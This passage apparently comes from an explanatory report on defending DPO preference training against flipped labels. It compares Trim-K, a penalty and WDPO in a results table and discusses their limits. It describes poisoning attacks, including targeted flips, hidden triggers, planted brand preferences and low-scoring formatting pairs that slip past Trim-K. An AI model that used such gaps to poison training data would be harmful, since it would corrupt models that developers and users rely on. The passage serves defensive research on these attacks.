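where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 50 with a score of 1 and the rest with a score of 0.2. Without a defence, 50 flips could shift the gradient by up to 0.05. Dropping the top 50 pairs reduces the attack's largest possible effect to about 0.01, but losing those pairs could shift the gradient by up to 0.06.

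This formula always gives a higher limit than the one for doing nothing, so it doesn't justify trimming by itself. Trimming helps if the dropped pairs would have taught the model much the same thing as the remaining ones. A developer can't measure that exactly without clean labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their limits don't show which defence works best, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

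The main experiment flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 Reddit comparisons, which the team calls a severe stress test. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers and those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. Lower values are better because they mean the two models are closer. The "penalty" discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, and WDPO is an earlier method built for data that shift between groups or over time.

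| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

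Noise-corrected DPO was the best defence against random label flips, though it had the advantage of being given the true error rate. It was the worst method in the table against targeted flips, where its model ended up nearly four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO's did.

Trim-K's best result came against an attack that flipped exactly the pairs Trim-K drops. Against the aimed attack, those pairs included only 42% of the false labels, and Trim-K did slightly worse than no defence. Adding the penalty to Trim-K helped a great deal, but the penalty alone produced more than nine-tenths of the improvement. WDPO did best against the aimed attack, but it also moved the model furthest when there was no attack.

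The zero for Trim-K in the "No flips" column is for a developer who knows there are no flips and so drops nothing. When the team dropped 30% of a clean dataset, the distance was 0.018. The guarantee doesn't hold if $K$ is too low, but setting it too high wastes data. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the team chose $K$ by comparing the resulting models with one trained on clean labels, which a real developer wouldn't have. For Trim-K without the penalty, dropping nothing worked best in eight of nine runs.

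Smaller attacks are more realistic, and against them the defences were often worse than no defence. On three datasets with 5% of labels flipped, every method that used the penalty landed at least twice as far from the clean model as undefended DPO did. Many of the planted-label attacks described earlier used less than 5%.

But those attacks had narrower aims, and an average distance over many answers could miss a hidden trigger or a preference for one brand. Trim-K might miss such attacks too. The pairs that taught a reward model to favour lists differed only in formatting, so they would probably score low and Trim-K would keep them.

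The guarantees apply only to log-linear models. In a preliminary test on a small neural network with 30% of labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty reduced the distance from 0.213 to 0.115. The penalty alone reduced it to 0.141, and Trim-K alone raised it to 0.297. The network's inputs were fixed summaries of the text, and the team hasn't reported using Trim-K to train a full language model.
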